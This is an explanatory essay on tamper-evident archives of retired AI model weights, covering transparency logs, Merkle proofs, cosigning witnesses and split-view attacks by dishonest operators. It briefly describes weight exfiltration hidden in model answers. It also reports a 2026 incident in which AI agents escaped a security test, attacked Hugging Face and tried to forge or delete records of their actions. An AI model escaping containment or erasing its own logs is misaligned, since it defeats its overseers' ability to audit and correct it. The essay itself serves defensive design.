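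Newspapers have an extra advantage in countries with legal deposit, where publishers must give the national library a copy of what they publish. The library has a duty to keep its copy, and the archive's keeper has no control over that.

The owner of a repository on a public code host such as GitHub can rewrite its whole history and upload the new version over the old one. The date on each change also comes from the author's own computer. Git, the software behind GitHub, links every saved change to the one before by its hash, which is why Decentralized Thoughts compares GitHub to a centralized timestamping service with a public repository. Anyone who cloned the repository before a rewrite still has the old chain. Popular programs have thousands of clones, but a repository that holds only the digests of retired models might have none.

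A web archive is beyond the keeper's direct control, so it complements a post on the keeper's own site well. It is still vulnerable to the administrator in Todd's example and to a takedown request from the keeper.

A public body controls the entry and its date in an official register, such as a government gazette or a stock-market regulator's database of company filings. A company can correct a filing later, but the original normally stays on file, and a false statement in it can have legal consequences. All the copies may depend on one government, so a register is a poor choice if the feared insider works for that government.

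A newspaper notice and a Bitcoin proof work well together because they have different weaknesses. The notice is expensive and slow to look up, but anyone can read it without software, and a second notice giving a different digest for the same model would also be public. The Bitcoin proof is free and gives a more exact date, but it is useless to someone who has lost the file. No single organization, including the keeper, controls both.

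### What developers publish now

Developers that release a model's weights get much of this protection without extra work, because everyone who downloads the model has a copy outside the developer's control. If NVIDIA, for example, altered its own copy of an old model from its NGC catalog, thousands of people outside the company could prove it with the signed manifest that came with their download.

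Outsiders can't independently confirm a closed model's original hash, because the developer holds the only legitimate copies of the weights. Anthropic's preservation commitment of November 2025 doesn't include publishing hashes. A company in that position could start with a short notice and a proof file for each retired model.

A digest cannot reveal changes made before it was published, so waiting to publish it weakens the protection. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. If it first published a digest of the model's weights that December, outsiders would need other evidence that nobody had altered them in the eleven months between.

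## Append-only logs run by separate organizations

On the day a keeper archives a model in 2026, an insider could use OpenTimestamps to timestamp two digests in Bitcoin: y, from the true weights, and y′, from an altered copy the insider has prepared. Both would get genuine proofs. In 2031 the insider could move the altered copy into the vault, delete the proof for y, and give a challenger the proof for y′. That proof would pass the challenger's check, because y′ did exist in 2026.

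Because a timestamp cannot rule out a second digest, the challenger needs a list of every digest registered under the model's name. Anyone who reads the list can see whether it contains both y and y′. Ideally, somebody reads it in 2026, while the people who archived the weights still remember what happened.

Such a list works only under four conditions. Any removal of an entry must be detectable, or the insider would remove y. Verifiers must reject any digest that is not on the list, or the insider would leave y′ off it. The model must have one fixed name, and somebody must read the entries. A transparency log meets the first condition by design, while the other three depend on rules and people.

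### How the log works

A transparency log is a numbered list of entries with a Merkle tree over it. A timestamping service builds a new tree for every round, but a log has a single tree that keeps growing as the operator adds entries at the right-hand end. From time to time the operator signs a checkpoint, which contains the log's name, the number of entries and the current root. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

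```
                        R8
               /                  \
           abcd                    efgh
          /    \                  /    \
        ab      cd              ef      gh
       /  \    /  \            /  \    /  \
      a    b  c    d          e    f  g    h
entry 0    1  2    3          4    5  6    7
```

Here a is the hash of entry 0, ab is H(a ‖ b), abcd is H(ab ‖ cd), and so on up to the root, R8.

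An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose entry 5 contains the reference digest of an archived model. A challenger has the entry and a checkpoint for eight entries, and the keeper supplies three hashes: e, gh and abcd. The challenger computes

```
f    = H(entry 5)
ef   = H(e ‖ f)
efgh = H(ef ‖ gh)
R8   = H(abcd ‖ efgh)
```

and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. This is the same calculation as for one file in an archive's own Merkle tree.

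A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown between two checkpoints. Suppose somebody saved a checkpoint when the log had four entries. Its root, R4, was abcd. When the log has six entries, the tree is

```
            R6
          /    \
      abcd      ef
     /    \    /  \
   ab      cd e    f
```

The operator supplies one hash, ef. The person with the old checkpoint computes H(R4 ‖ ef) and compares it with R6. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged, because the new root is computed from their old one. If the operator had altered entry 2, the left half of the tree would hash to a different value, z. To pass the check, the operator would need a hash x for which H(R4 ‖ x) equals H(z ‖ ef), which is a collision.

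Going from four entries to six is an easy case because four entries fill a complete subtree, so the old root appears in the new tree. When the log grows from six entries to eight, the old root R6 appears nowhere in the new tree, so the operator supplies the hashes abcd, ef and gh. The checker uses these three hashes to compute both H(abcd ‖ ef), which must equal R6, and H(abcd ‖ H(ef ‖ gh)), which must equal R8.

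Either proof takes only about 30 hashes, roughly a kilobyte, even for a log with a billion entries. Somebody who saved one checkpoint in 2026, a few lines of text, can confirm in 2031 that every entry it covers is still there and unaltered.

### Finding every entry for one model

The insider's inclusion proof for y′ looks the same whether or not y is also in the log. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes this limitation in a small service that logs people's encryption keys under their email addresses. An inclusion proof shows that a key is in the log, but not that it is the latest one for that address. To find any other keys for the address, a reader has to download the whole log and pick out the matching entries, which Valsorda's software has an option to do.

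Reading every entry is practical for a small log but burdensome for the huge logs that record website certificates. Valsorda and others are working on verifiable indexes, which would let a reader look up one name and get a proof that the answer is complete. They expected these to be ready for production use before the end of 2026.

The reader also needs a recent checkpoint, because an operator could hide the newest entries by handing out an old one. Valsorda's first version of the software did not guard against this. The fix was to check the dates that independent servers add when they sign a checkpoint.

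The keeper should choose a rule for naming models before it makes the first log entry. Otherwise an insider could register y for "atlas-3" and y′ for "Atlas 3 (final)", and someone who searched for one name could miss the other entry. Valsorda's service handles a similar problem by removing spaces from email addresses and converting them to lowercase before logging them, since few users would think to search for every variant of their own address. A good name is the exact identifier customers typed to reach the model, because it also remains in their own records.

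The same insider could register y in one log and y′ in another, or sign the two entries with different keys. So the keeper also has to announce the valid log and key in advance, in a place it cannot later edit, such as a newspaper notice. A verifier then ignores any entry that is in another log or signed with another key.

If an unreleased model's name is secret, the log needs a further step to hide it. Outsiders could guess a name and check it against a plain hash, so Valsorda uses a verifiable random function instead. Only the holder of a secret key can compute the function's value for a name, so nobody else can test guesses. Each name has exactly one value, and the key holder can prove that a value is correct. If an archive did this, two entries for the same secret model would carry the same value, and a reader would notice the match without learning the name. But a slightly different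 name gives an unrelated value, so an outsider who knows the real names must still check that the keeper followed the naming rule.

### Who does what

The work around a log falls to several parties:

- The *submitter* sends entries to the log. For an archive, this is the keeper.
- The *operator* adds the entries, publishes them and signs checkpoints.
- A *cosigning witness* is an independent server that signs a checkpoint only after verifying that the log has merely grown since the last one it signed. Its signature makes it hard for the operator to show different people different logs.
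- A *monitor* reads the entries and raises an alarm about unexpected ones.

A cosigning witness does much less than an archival witness. It never receives the weights and leaves reading the entries to the monitors, so it cannot detect that a model has two digests. It needs to store only the latest checkpoint for each log, and therefore costs so little that, according to Valsorda, organizations can run one for free as a public service.

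Most logs rely on the owner of a name to monitor it. For example, a company can recognize a false certificate for its website because it knows which ones it requested. With archived weights, the keeper owns the name and is also the suspect, so someone else must do the monitoring. An outsider cannot tell whether y or y′ is genuine, but a second digest under the same name is enough reason to raise an alarm.

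If the insider registers only y′, a monitor will see one ordinary entry rather than a pair. Archival witnesses who checked the weights protect against this.

### Certificate Transparency

The idea became widespread through the certificates that identify websites. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that website owners can search for certificates they never requested. The logs make it likely that somebody will discover a bad certificate, though they do not stop an authority from issuing one. The receipts that exposed WoSign's backdating came from such logs.

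An archive should not copy Certificate Transparency's compromise of accepting a promise to log an entry in place of proof that it was logged. Website owners expect a certificate within seconds, but an inclusion proof is available only after the log operator has added the entry and published a new root. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) explains that the operator therefore returns a signed promise to add the certificate, within 24 hours under Chrome's rules. The browser accepts this promise without requiring an inclusion proof. A certificate authority that colludes with log operators can therefore get browsers to accept a certificate that never appears in any log.

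Browsers limit this risk by requiring several promises. According to *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025), Mozilla requires two promises from different operators for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and three promises for a longer one. Chrome also compares a small sample of the promises it receives with the certificates that Google knows about. Educated Guesswork concedes that this will eventually catch many unlogged certificates, but objects that the public then depends on Google to do the checking.

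A keeper that has just spent hours hashing a terabyte can wait for an inclusion proof. Verifiers should accept nothing less.

In 2026 the certificate logs are busy and well maintained, but they accept only certificates, and operators replace them often. McPherrin announced in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, was closing an older family of logs; it also runs newer ones. Valsorda (2026) reported in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* closing a log on schedule in January and leaving a downloadable copy.

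### The Go checksum database

Google runs a log whose entries are much like those an archive needs. Programmers who use the language Go build software from modules that other people publish, and they need to know that they received the same module as everyone else. Google records in the log the name, version and hash of every module version that passes through its download service. The standard command for installing a module checks an inclusion proof each time, and publishers do not have to manage any keys.

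The log does not prove that Google fetched the right code. According to Valsorda, the downloads leave no evidence that an outsider could check later, so the log protects users by holding Google to whatever it recorded. Independent services read the entries, and one, GopherWatch, notifies subscribers when a new module version appears.

Each entry in the database records a module's name, version and hash, and the same format would suit an archive of models well. However, the database accepts only Go modules, so a keeper could use it only by publishing the model's hash inside one.

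### Sigsum

Sigsum is a free log system for signed checksums of any kind of file. According to a poster by Möller of Glasklar Teknik, each 128-byte entry contains a 32-byte checksum, a 32-byte hash of the signer's public key, and a 64-byte signature. The entry contains no name, date or file data. Cosigning witnesses supply the date by adding the time to their signatures.

According to the poster, the designers had in mind an attacker who has the signer's secret key, controls how the signer distributes files, controls the log and its key, and has corrupted a few of the cosigning witnesses. That is close to a chief executive who has also bribed the log's operator. Sigsum's design document calls the system secure if a monitor can discover every signed checksum that a user would accept. For an archive, this means that either monitors can discover y′ or it is useless to the insider.

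Because an entry has no name, a keeper would need a signing key that it uses only for archived models. A monitor looks for entries with that key's hash and asks the keeper for the statement behind each one, which identifies the model. The keeper has to preserve these statements. Valsorda's service also logs hashes instead of the original text, and Valsorda warns that losing the text would look exactly like hiding something. A monitor should therefore treat an entry as a possible second digest if the keeper can't produce its statement.

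Sigsum leaves out the text because nobody can delete an entry, so if submitters could write freely, an offensive or illegal message would stay in the log. The log also hashes each submission again, so inserting chosen content would take a lot of computation.

The system is usable in 2026 but small. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first standard policy, a file that specifies which logs and witnesses verifiers should trust. The policy lists two logs, run by Glasklar Teknik and Mullvad VPN, and three cosigning witnesses, run by the same two companies and Tillitis. All three companies have the same parent, which Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness.

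Sigsum logs are small, which makes them easy to monitor. An example in Möller's poster, from April 2025, shows a log with 5,057 entries, which at 128 bytes each come to about 650 kilobytes. However, according to Debian's manual page for *sigsum-monitor*, the project's own monitor is unfinished, does not verify the witnesses' signatures, and saves no state between runs. An organization that wants to monitor an archive for decades would have to write a better monitor.

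### Rekor

Rekor is the log of Sigstore, the project behind the free software for signing AI models. Chainguard's *An Introduction to Rekor* compares it to a bulletin board where anyone can post but nobody can remove a post. Each entry records a signature and information about who made it.

A signed model is in Rekor only if the signer used a method that records the signature there. By default, as Red Hat explains, the signer logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub, receives a certificate for that identity, and signs the model's manifest. Rekor records the signing, and anyone who later verifies the model also checks that record. But the software also lets a company sign with its own key. The resulting file then contains only the key or certificate needed to check the signature, with no log entry, so a keeper that used this option would have a valid signature but no public record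 of it.

Rekor is changing in ways that affect an archive. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that a redesigned version was ready for general use, and Sigstore's earlier post *Rekor v2* said that cosigning would be built in. The Sigstore community runs a public log of this kind and, according to Sigstore, starts a new one about every six months. NVIDIA, which has moved one of its tools to the new version, notes that the operators freeze the old logs and that the search function is gone. It also notes that entries no longer come with a signed time, so signers must get one from an ordinary timestamping service.

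To find every entry a keeper made between 2026 and 2031, a monitor would thus have to read about ten logs from end to end. The missing time is a smaller problem, because each log accepts entries for only a short period, which limits how far a date can be wrong. An ordinary timestamping service can backdate an entry, but nobody can add an entry in 2031 to a log that closed in 2027 without producing a checkpoint that conflicts with the final one.

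### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Anyone who had the matching secret keys and could intercept traffic might have impersonated the service to users whose software trusted Fina.

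Fina submitted the certificates to public logs, so the evidence was available from the start. The first public mention of the problem was a post on the forum Hacker News on September 1, 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate. Two people then reported it directly to Cloudflare, but staff misjudged both reports. The responsible team learned of it from a mailing list on September 3.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it runs certificate logs and sells a service that includes alerts about unexpected certificates. It gave three reasons for its failure. Its alerts did not work for certificates issued to IP addresses. It had so many legitimate certificates that staff could not review every alert by hand. Because there were so many alerts, it had not turned them on for all of its own domains.

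Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and destroyed the keys, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them. Cloudflare considered the discovery lucky, since most programs that use the service do not require a certificate to be in a log. An attacker would have kept the certificate out of the logs. An archive's verifiers can close this gap by refusing any digest without an inclusion proof.

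*Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* (Yang and Nakarikanti) describes how Cloudflare later reduced unnecessary alerts. The alerts covered more than 650,000 customer domains, and most concerned routine renewals by Cloudflare itself. One customer who switched them off said, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." Cloudflare now records the hash of each new key before it requests a certificate, and sends no alert when a logged certificate contains a key it recognizes.

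An archive has the opposite problem because it might add only five entries a year. If a monitor broke in 2027, the failure could go unnoticed until 2031. The keeper could prevent this by making an entry every month, even if only to record that there are no new models. If a monitor then finds no entry for a month, either the keeper or the monitoring has failed.

Software for monitoring logs is becoming easier to use. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) reports on work to make a monitor for Rekor ready for production. Anyone with a GitHub repository can run the monitor, which reports new entries under a chosen identity. The paper also proposes a hosted service where people could sign up for alerts through a web form. If researchers and former users of a model could subscribe to alerts for the keeper's name, the archive would not depend on one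 organization to watch the log.

### Ledgers proposed for AI systems

AI researchers have suggested similar records. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a thief who controls a developer's servers and smuggles the weights out in small pieces hidden in the model's ordinary answers. The proposed defense uses the DiFR method to check a sample of the answers on a separate machine, which works only if nobody has tampered with the stored answers or the model files.

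An appendix therefore suggests keeping one Merkle tree for the answers and another, the "model ledger", with a leaf for every saved version of a model. When a server loads a model into memory, it hashes the model and checks that the hash is in the ledger. Every system that consults the ledger keeps its own list of the hashes it has encountered and periodically checks that they are all still in the ledger. An attacker would have to compromise many systems at once to remove an entry unnoticed.

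The suggestion is brief, and the paper's experiments do not test it. It would protect models in daily use against an intruder, but it is weaker for a retired model. No server loads a retired model anymore, so the systems that store its hash will disappear as the company replaces its equipment. The developer also owns all of these systems, so its leadership can have every list changed. Both problems would be smaller if people outside the company kept the lists, such as customers and researchers who used the model. They could save a checkpoint instead of individual hashes, since one consistency proof then covers every earlier entry.

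Checking that old hashes are still present would also not reveal a newly added one. If someone adds y′ to the ledger alongside y, every hash the outsiders remember is still there, so they need to look for second entries as well.

If the developer runs the ledger, people still have to trust the developer. Brömme gave the same warning about logs of AI agents' actions after a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Investigators found that some agents had tried to forge, edit or delete the records of their actions. Insiders who tamper with evidence can therefore include AI agents, and a record that such an agent can access is an unreliable reference for the original hash.

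Moving the log elsewhere does not ensure that the records sent to it are genuine. Brömme points out that a compromised system could suppress the real record and submit a harmless substitute, which the log would then preserve unchanged. A monitor can check for missing records only if an independent source shows what the log should contain. Archives of AI models often have such a source, because developers announce which models they retire. If Anthropic kept a log of this kind, for example, a monitor could go through its public list of retired models and check that each has exactly one original entry.

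### An entry for archived weights

The keeper could write a short statement for each model and submit the statement's hash to a log such as Sigsum's. For an invented developer, it might look like this:

```
register    archive.example.com
number      17
type        original
model       atlas-3
digest      sha256:9f3c...
covers      manifest of 209 files
archived    2026-12-05
witnesses   sha256:70be...
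previous    sha256:c81d...
```

The digest line holds the reference digest, or a salted commitment if the model is secret. The witnesses line holds a hash of the archival witnesses' signed statements, so that nobody can later swap them for others. The last line holds the hash of statement 16. Together with the running number, it lets a monitor see at once whether a statement is missing, even in a log shared with thousands of other submitters. If the keeper signed two statements with the number 17, both would be in the log under the same key.

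Honest keepers make mistakes, and a log without a way to correct them would tempt people to work around it. Suppose that in March 2027 the keeper discovers that the manifest left out the tokenizer. It submits a new statement:

```
number      23
type        correction
corrects    17
model       atlas-3
digest      sha256:41aa...
covers      manifest of 210 files
archived    2027-03-09
reason      number 17 omitted tokenizer.json
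witnesses   sha256:e206...
previous    sha256:5d90...
```

Statement 17 stays in the log and keeps its date. The new digest counts only from March 2027, and a verifier who asks about the model receives both statements. The witnesses compare the two manifests before signing the correction. They should find 209 identical lines and one new line, which shows that the weights are the same as in December. The tokenizer had no protection between December and March, so the witnesses need other evidence that it is the original, such as a copy from a production server.

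Sigsum follows a similar rule for its policies. According to Rudberg, the contents of a policy should never change once the project has released it under a name, and a revised policy gets a new name, so a proof that passed once will keep passing. However, a user's computer may hold another file with the same name, and the software will then use that file instead of the official one. For the same reason, an archive's verifiers should get the statements from the log's submitters and monitors and check their hashes, rather than rely on whatever file the keeper has labeled "current".

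The difficult case is a correction that changes the weights. The keeper may have archived the wrong version, but an insider who wants to replace the true weights would give the same explanation. The witnesses should demand as much evidence as for a new model, including hashes from the production servers if the model is still in service. The keeper should also preserve both sets of weights. If it deletes the first set, nobody can check what statement 17 referred to or how the two versions differed.

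## Preventing a log from showing different records to different people

Fixed names, running numbers and monitors help only if everyone reads the same log. A log operator who colludes with the keeper can create a split view by maintaining two versions of the log, showing one to the public and the other to an auditor who arrives years later.

### Two trees under one key

Suppose entry 5 of an eight-entry log contains y, the digest of a model's true weights, and the other entries belong to other submitters. The operator builds a second tree in which entry 5 contains y′, the digest of altered weights. If f is the hash of the true entry and f′ the hash of the false one, the roots are

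```
for the public:    R8  = H( abcd ‖ H( H(e ‖ f)  ‖ gh ) )
for the auditor:   R8′ = H( abcd ‖ H( H(e ‖ f′) ‖ gh ) )
```

The operator signs both trees. Monitors who read the public tree find one entry for the model and have no reason for alarm. In 2031 the auditor receives R8′ with a valid inclusion proof for y′. Both trees can keep growing, and the operator can give a valid consistency proof for each as long as entries are only added. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) calls showing different trees to different people the most significant attack available to a log. The usual checks miss it because, as Treitz (2026) explains in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, a consistency proof compares what one person receives with what that person received before, not with what others received.

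The operator doesn't have to prepare the false tree in advance, because an auditor who has no earlier checkpoint cannot tell whether it dates from 2026 or from the morning of the audit. Here a log with a dishonest operator is weaker than a Bitcoin timestamp, which at least shows that y′ existed in 2026.

The operator's plan works only if nobody ever has both signed checkpoints. Anyone who did could prove the fraud by showing that the checkpoints have the same log size but different root hashes.

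### How a cosigning witness checks a log

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a shared specification for cosigning witnesses, sets out how a witness confirms that a log has only grown:

1. The log's operator sends the witness a new signed checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that the witness cosigned for this log, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness verifies the signature with the key it has on file for that log.
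3. It compares the stated old size with its own record. If they differ, it rejects the request and returns the size it has stored.
4. It verifies the consistency proof. If the two checkpoints have the same size, their roots must be identical.
5. It saves the new checkpoint and then returns its own signature, which includes the time.

The witness must check the old size and save the new checkpoint as one indivisible operation. Otherwise two requests that arrive together could both pass the check, and the smaller checkpoint could overwrite the larger one in the witness's record. The operator could then get the witness to sign a different continuation of the log.

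Suppose a witness has cosigned R8. If the operator submits R8′, the sizes match but the roots don't, so the witness refuses. Adding a ninth entry to the false tree doesn't help, because the operator would need a proof from R8 to a root computed from f′, which requires a hash collision. The attempt also risks exposing the operator, since the witness may keep the rejected checkpoint, which carries the log's valid signature.

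According to *tlog cosignature*, a companion specification, users should verify enough of these signatures before they trust an inclusion proof. The signatures come with the proof, so an auditor can check them even if the witnesses have since shut down.

A new witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the first one it receives. *The GCP OmniWitness*, Transparency.dev's instructions for a free witness program, says the program accepts that first checkpoint without this check. In 2031 an operator could therefore show the false tree to several newly installed witnesses and get genuine signatures on it. Those signatures would be dated 2031, so an auditor should require cosignatures made soon after the weights were archived.

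Someone who steals a witness's key can skip the checks. Glasklar Teknik's *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* suggests keeping the key in a small hardware device that stores the last signed state of each log and signs a new one only if given a valid consistency proof. Protecting a log's own key the same way would stop an intruder from signing a second tree, but not an operator who chooses to keep the key elsewhere.

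### What a cosignature leaves unchecked

Cosigning witnesses do not check whether an entry is true, so they would sign an entry for y′ just as they would sign one for y. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of firmware (the software built into devices), where a witness cannot tell whether the firmware is legitimate.

Möller (2022) pointed out on Sigsum's mailing list that it takes two cosignatures from the same witness to show that everything in the smaller tree is still in the larger one, because a single cosignature might be the first that the witness ever made. Möller later concluded that a cosignature is best understood as evidence that the log has published an entry in a way that is hard to undo. That is what an archive needs, provided that a monitor reads what the log has published.

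### How many signatures to require

If there are n witnesses and everyone requires signatures from k of them on a checkpoint, where k is more than n/2, any two groups of signers overlap. Two conflicting checkpoints need 2k signatures in total, so at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness never signs conflicting checkpoints, so a split view requires at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses as well as a dishonest operator.

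With 15 witnesses, the choice of k has these effects:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Missing witnesses that stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 13 | 11 | 3 |

One dishonest witness can defeat a requirement of eight signatures, even though eight is a majority. The operator shows the public tree to seven honest witnesses and the false tree to the other seven. The dishonest witness signs both, so each tree has eight signatures. When k is 10, four dishonest witnesses are too few. The operator can split the 11 honest ones no more evenly than five and six, which gives the two trees nine and ten signatures. With five dishonest witnesses, the operator can split the ten honest ones evenly, and each tree gets ten signatures.

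Sigsum's developers discussed this case in January 2025. Dahlberg suggested requiring 8 of 15 signatures for one of their logs, and Möller described the attack with one compromised witness. Dahlberg (2025) replied that the rule was for ordinary users and that monitors should behave differently. If auditors require 8 signatures and monitors require 14, their checkpoints share at least 8 + 14 − 15 = 7 signers, so the attack would need at least seven compromised witnesses instead of one. But the witness protocol doesn't yet specify how monitors would collect the extra signatures.

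Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign, which favors a lower threshold. Möller found that k honest witnesses are enough both to keep the log running and to rule out a split view if the threshold k is more than two thirds of the total, such as 3 of 4, 7 of 10 or 11 of 15. With fewer than four witnesses, all of them must sign, so a single failure stops the log.

Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) proved a similar result in *Think Global, Act Local*: with 3F + 1 witnesses and a threshold of 2F + 1, a log can tolerate F dishonest witnesses. They also found that every honest witness must then be online all the time, since the dishonest ones may stay silent, and they considered this unrealistic. It is much less of a problem for an archive, because a keeper that registers five models a year can ask an absent witness again the next day, while a browser has to decide within seconds.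 Permanent closures are a better reason not to set the threshold too high. Over several decades, 3 of 15 witnesses may well disappear, which would make a threshold of 13 impossible to meet, so 11 is more sensible.

### When the auditor and the public trust different witnesses

The arithmetic assumes that everybody chooses from the same n witnesses. Suppose monitors rely on three universities, auditors rely on three accounting firms, and each group requires all three of its signatures. The operator shows y to the universities and y′ to the firms. The split view succeeds even though all six witnesses are honest and each has seen a log that only grows. Möller wrote in 2022 that if users and monitors trust entirely separate witnesses, the log can show each set a completely different tree "with no one noticing."

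Meiklejohn and colleagues' proof also requires that a user and somebody who keeps a full copy of the log use the same set of witnesses. If they do, the proof rules out a split view between them. The paper leaves how to change the set to future research.

An archive's witness list will change over time as witnesses close and others replace them. Suppose that monitors in 2026 use 15 witnesses with a threshold of 11, and that six of the witnesses have been replaced by 2040. The old and new lists together name 21 witnesses, so a checkpoint accepted under the old list and one accepted under the new list share at least 11 + 11 − 21 = 1 signer. After a seventh replacement, they may share none, and the log could show different records to a monitor with the old list and an auditor with the new one. To prevent this, each new witness should start from a checkpoint that the existing witnesses have cosigned,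 and the auditor should check an entry from 2026 against the witness list from 2026.

The auditor also needs to get that list from somebody other than the keeper. According to Rudberg, users of one program used to copy the list of trusted logs and witnesses from the program's own release instructions. A dishonest keeper could similarly give an auditor a list of witnesses that no monitor uses. Sigsum now includes standard lists in its software. A keeper could print its list in the same newspaper notice that names the valid log and key.

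Möller also suggested letting witnesses stay anonymous until the log has committed to a checkpoint. This would make split views harder to maintain, because the operator wouldn't know which tree to show to whom. In the current protocol the operator does know, because it contacts each witness directly.

An operator can also hide new entries by giving monitors only old checkpoints, which doesn't require a second tree. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) points out that nobody could prove this afterwards, because neither the log nor any witness has broken a rule. A monitor should therefore raise an alarm when the newest cosignature it can get is, say, two weeks old.

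### Fifteen devices and one organization

The quorum rule also assumes that witnesses become dishonest independently of one another. ArmoredWitness, a project of Google's TrustFabric team, shows how difficult that is to arrange. It is a small plug-in device built to run a witness. Its hardware and software designs are open to inspection, and a transparency log records its firmware updates. Transparency.dev reported that trusted custodians held 15 devices.

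Bribing one custodian would affect only one device. But all 15 devices get their software from TrustFabric, so an insider there who could issue a malicious update might control them all. Transparency.dev acknowledges this by counting TrustFabric as the single "reputational unit" behind the network. Requiring all 15 signatures would protect against such an insider no better than requiring one. Möller accepted the 8-of-15 rule because the easiest attack was probably through the software updates, which would compromise all the devices as easily as one. The firmware log would contain evidence of a malicious update, but somebody would have to notice it.

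*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* considers submitting every entry to two logs to prevent different people from being shown different records, but finds that this doesn't work in its setting, where the same group would run both logs.

### The Witness Network in 2026

The Witness Network is an attempt to recruit more organizations. It publishes lists of logs that want cosignatures, at three levels (testing, staging and production), and witnesses download the lists automatically. At least three organizations were running witnesses for it in 2026, but none of the three had announced a finished production service:

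- IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page lists a testing witness and a staging witness, both supported until December 21, 2029. Its production witness was under construction and had no launch date.
- Google had a development witness and a staging witness, and was still preparing one for production. It warned that the development witness might be reset without notice, after which it would presumably trust the next checkpoint it received.
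- Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a server that runs the newest, least tested version of its software and keeps its keys in ordinary files on an encrypted disk. If it fails at night, no alarm wakes anybody.

These three are more independent than 15 identical devices, but they aren't completely independent. IPng runs OmniWitness, which came from Google's TrustFabric team, so a flaw in that program could affect witnesses at both organizations.

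Under Möller's rule, all three of Sigsum's production witnesses would have to sign, and their operators share a parent company. A keeper in 2026 therefore cannot assemble even four independent production witnesses from these services, let alone 15. IPng commits to supporting its witnesses for at least three years and renews that commitment annually, which is generous for a free service but short for an archive.

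### Gossip among users

Before cosigning became practical, most proposals relied on gossip, in which people who use a log exchange the checkpoints they have received. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015), an early design for website certificates, assumed that participating browsers and web servers would not remove the gossip data. In 2020, Meiklejohn and colleagues reported that hardly anyone had deployed a gossip system. Treitz explains that browsers have no standard way to communicate with each other, and that home routers and firewalls make them hard to reach.

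Treitz also used an automated prover to analyze gossip in which users send their checkpoints to an honest monitor. The monitor can detect a split view and correctly attribute it to the log, but cannot prevent it. It also cannot determine whether a certificate authority was involved, because a checkpoint doesn't reveal the hidden certificate. For an archive, a gossiped checkpoint could therefore prove that the operator kept two trees, but not that the keeper had registered a second digest. Proving the second registration would also require the hidden entry, so an auditor should pass on the entire proof, not just the checkpoint.

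*Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) describes a gossip system for services such as messaging apps, where users already have contacts. Users sign what they receive from the server and forward it to their contacts through the same server. People who lose their phones need new keys, and a dishonest server could distribute false ones. Each user therefore accepts a contact's new key only after a majority of that person's other contacts have confirmed it. Anyone who resets a key must also check with one contact outside the system, for example by scanning a code in person. As long as the server has not compromised users too close together in the network, either all users end up with the same data or someone obtains public proof of the fraud.

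The design assumes that all users are always online, a simplification meant to be removed later. That assumption suits an archive poorly, since a retired model may have one auditor every few years. But the readers of a small log hardly need a protocol, because a researcher and a former customer can each save a checkpoint and compare the 64 characters of the root hash over the phone.

### Recording checkpoints on a blockchain

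A blockchain can do the work of a cosigning witness. Zhou (2024), in *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*, built a system that sends checkpoints from Rekor, Sigstore's log, to a smart contract, a small program that a blockchain's computers run jointly. Each submission includes the log's signature and a consistency proof from the previous checkpoint. The contract runs on Scroll, a network that regularly submits a summary of its records to Ethereum with a proof that it computed them correctly. At the time, using Scroll cost 20 to 100 times less than using Ethereum directly.

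Zhou justifies the extra machinery by arguing that a government could order several witnesses to cooperate, while Ethereum had more than a million validators (the participants who confirm its records) in August 2024. But Zhou agrees with many of the usual objections to blockchains, including fees and complexity. Complexity is the greater problem for an archive, because an auditor in 2050 would need working software for Rekor, Scroll and Ethereum to follow the proof.

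Timestamping each checkpoint in Bitcoin would be simpler but would protect less. It would stop an operator from inventing a false tree in 2031, but an operator who had two trees ready in 2026 could timestamp both. A contract like Zhou's accepts only one history, but the auditor must still know which contract is right, since the operator could set up another for the false tree.

### What a log of model digests needs

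A keeper that registers five models a year and makes one routine entry a month adds 17 entries a year, or 850 in 50 years. At about 300 bytes per entry, the whole log would be roughly a quarter of a megabyte, small enough for anyone who cares about the archive to keep a complete copy.

Such a log also takes little work to set up and cosign. Valsorda added transparency to a small key service in fewer than 500 lines of code. The witness protocol is designed for large numbers of rarely active logs, and IPng has tested its staging witness with 50,000. The keeper could run the log itself, but using one that another organization runs is safer. A keeper that ran its own log could create a second tree without an accomplice, so protection against this would depend entirely on the witnesses.

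A log should get new cosignatures every week, even when it has no new entries. The protocol allows this, and without it a monitor couldn't tell whether there are no new entries or the operator is withholding them.

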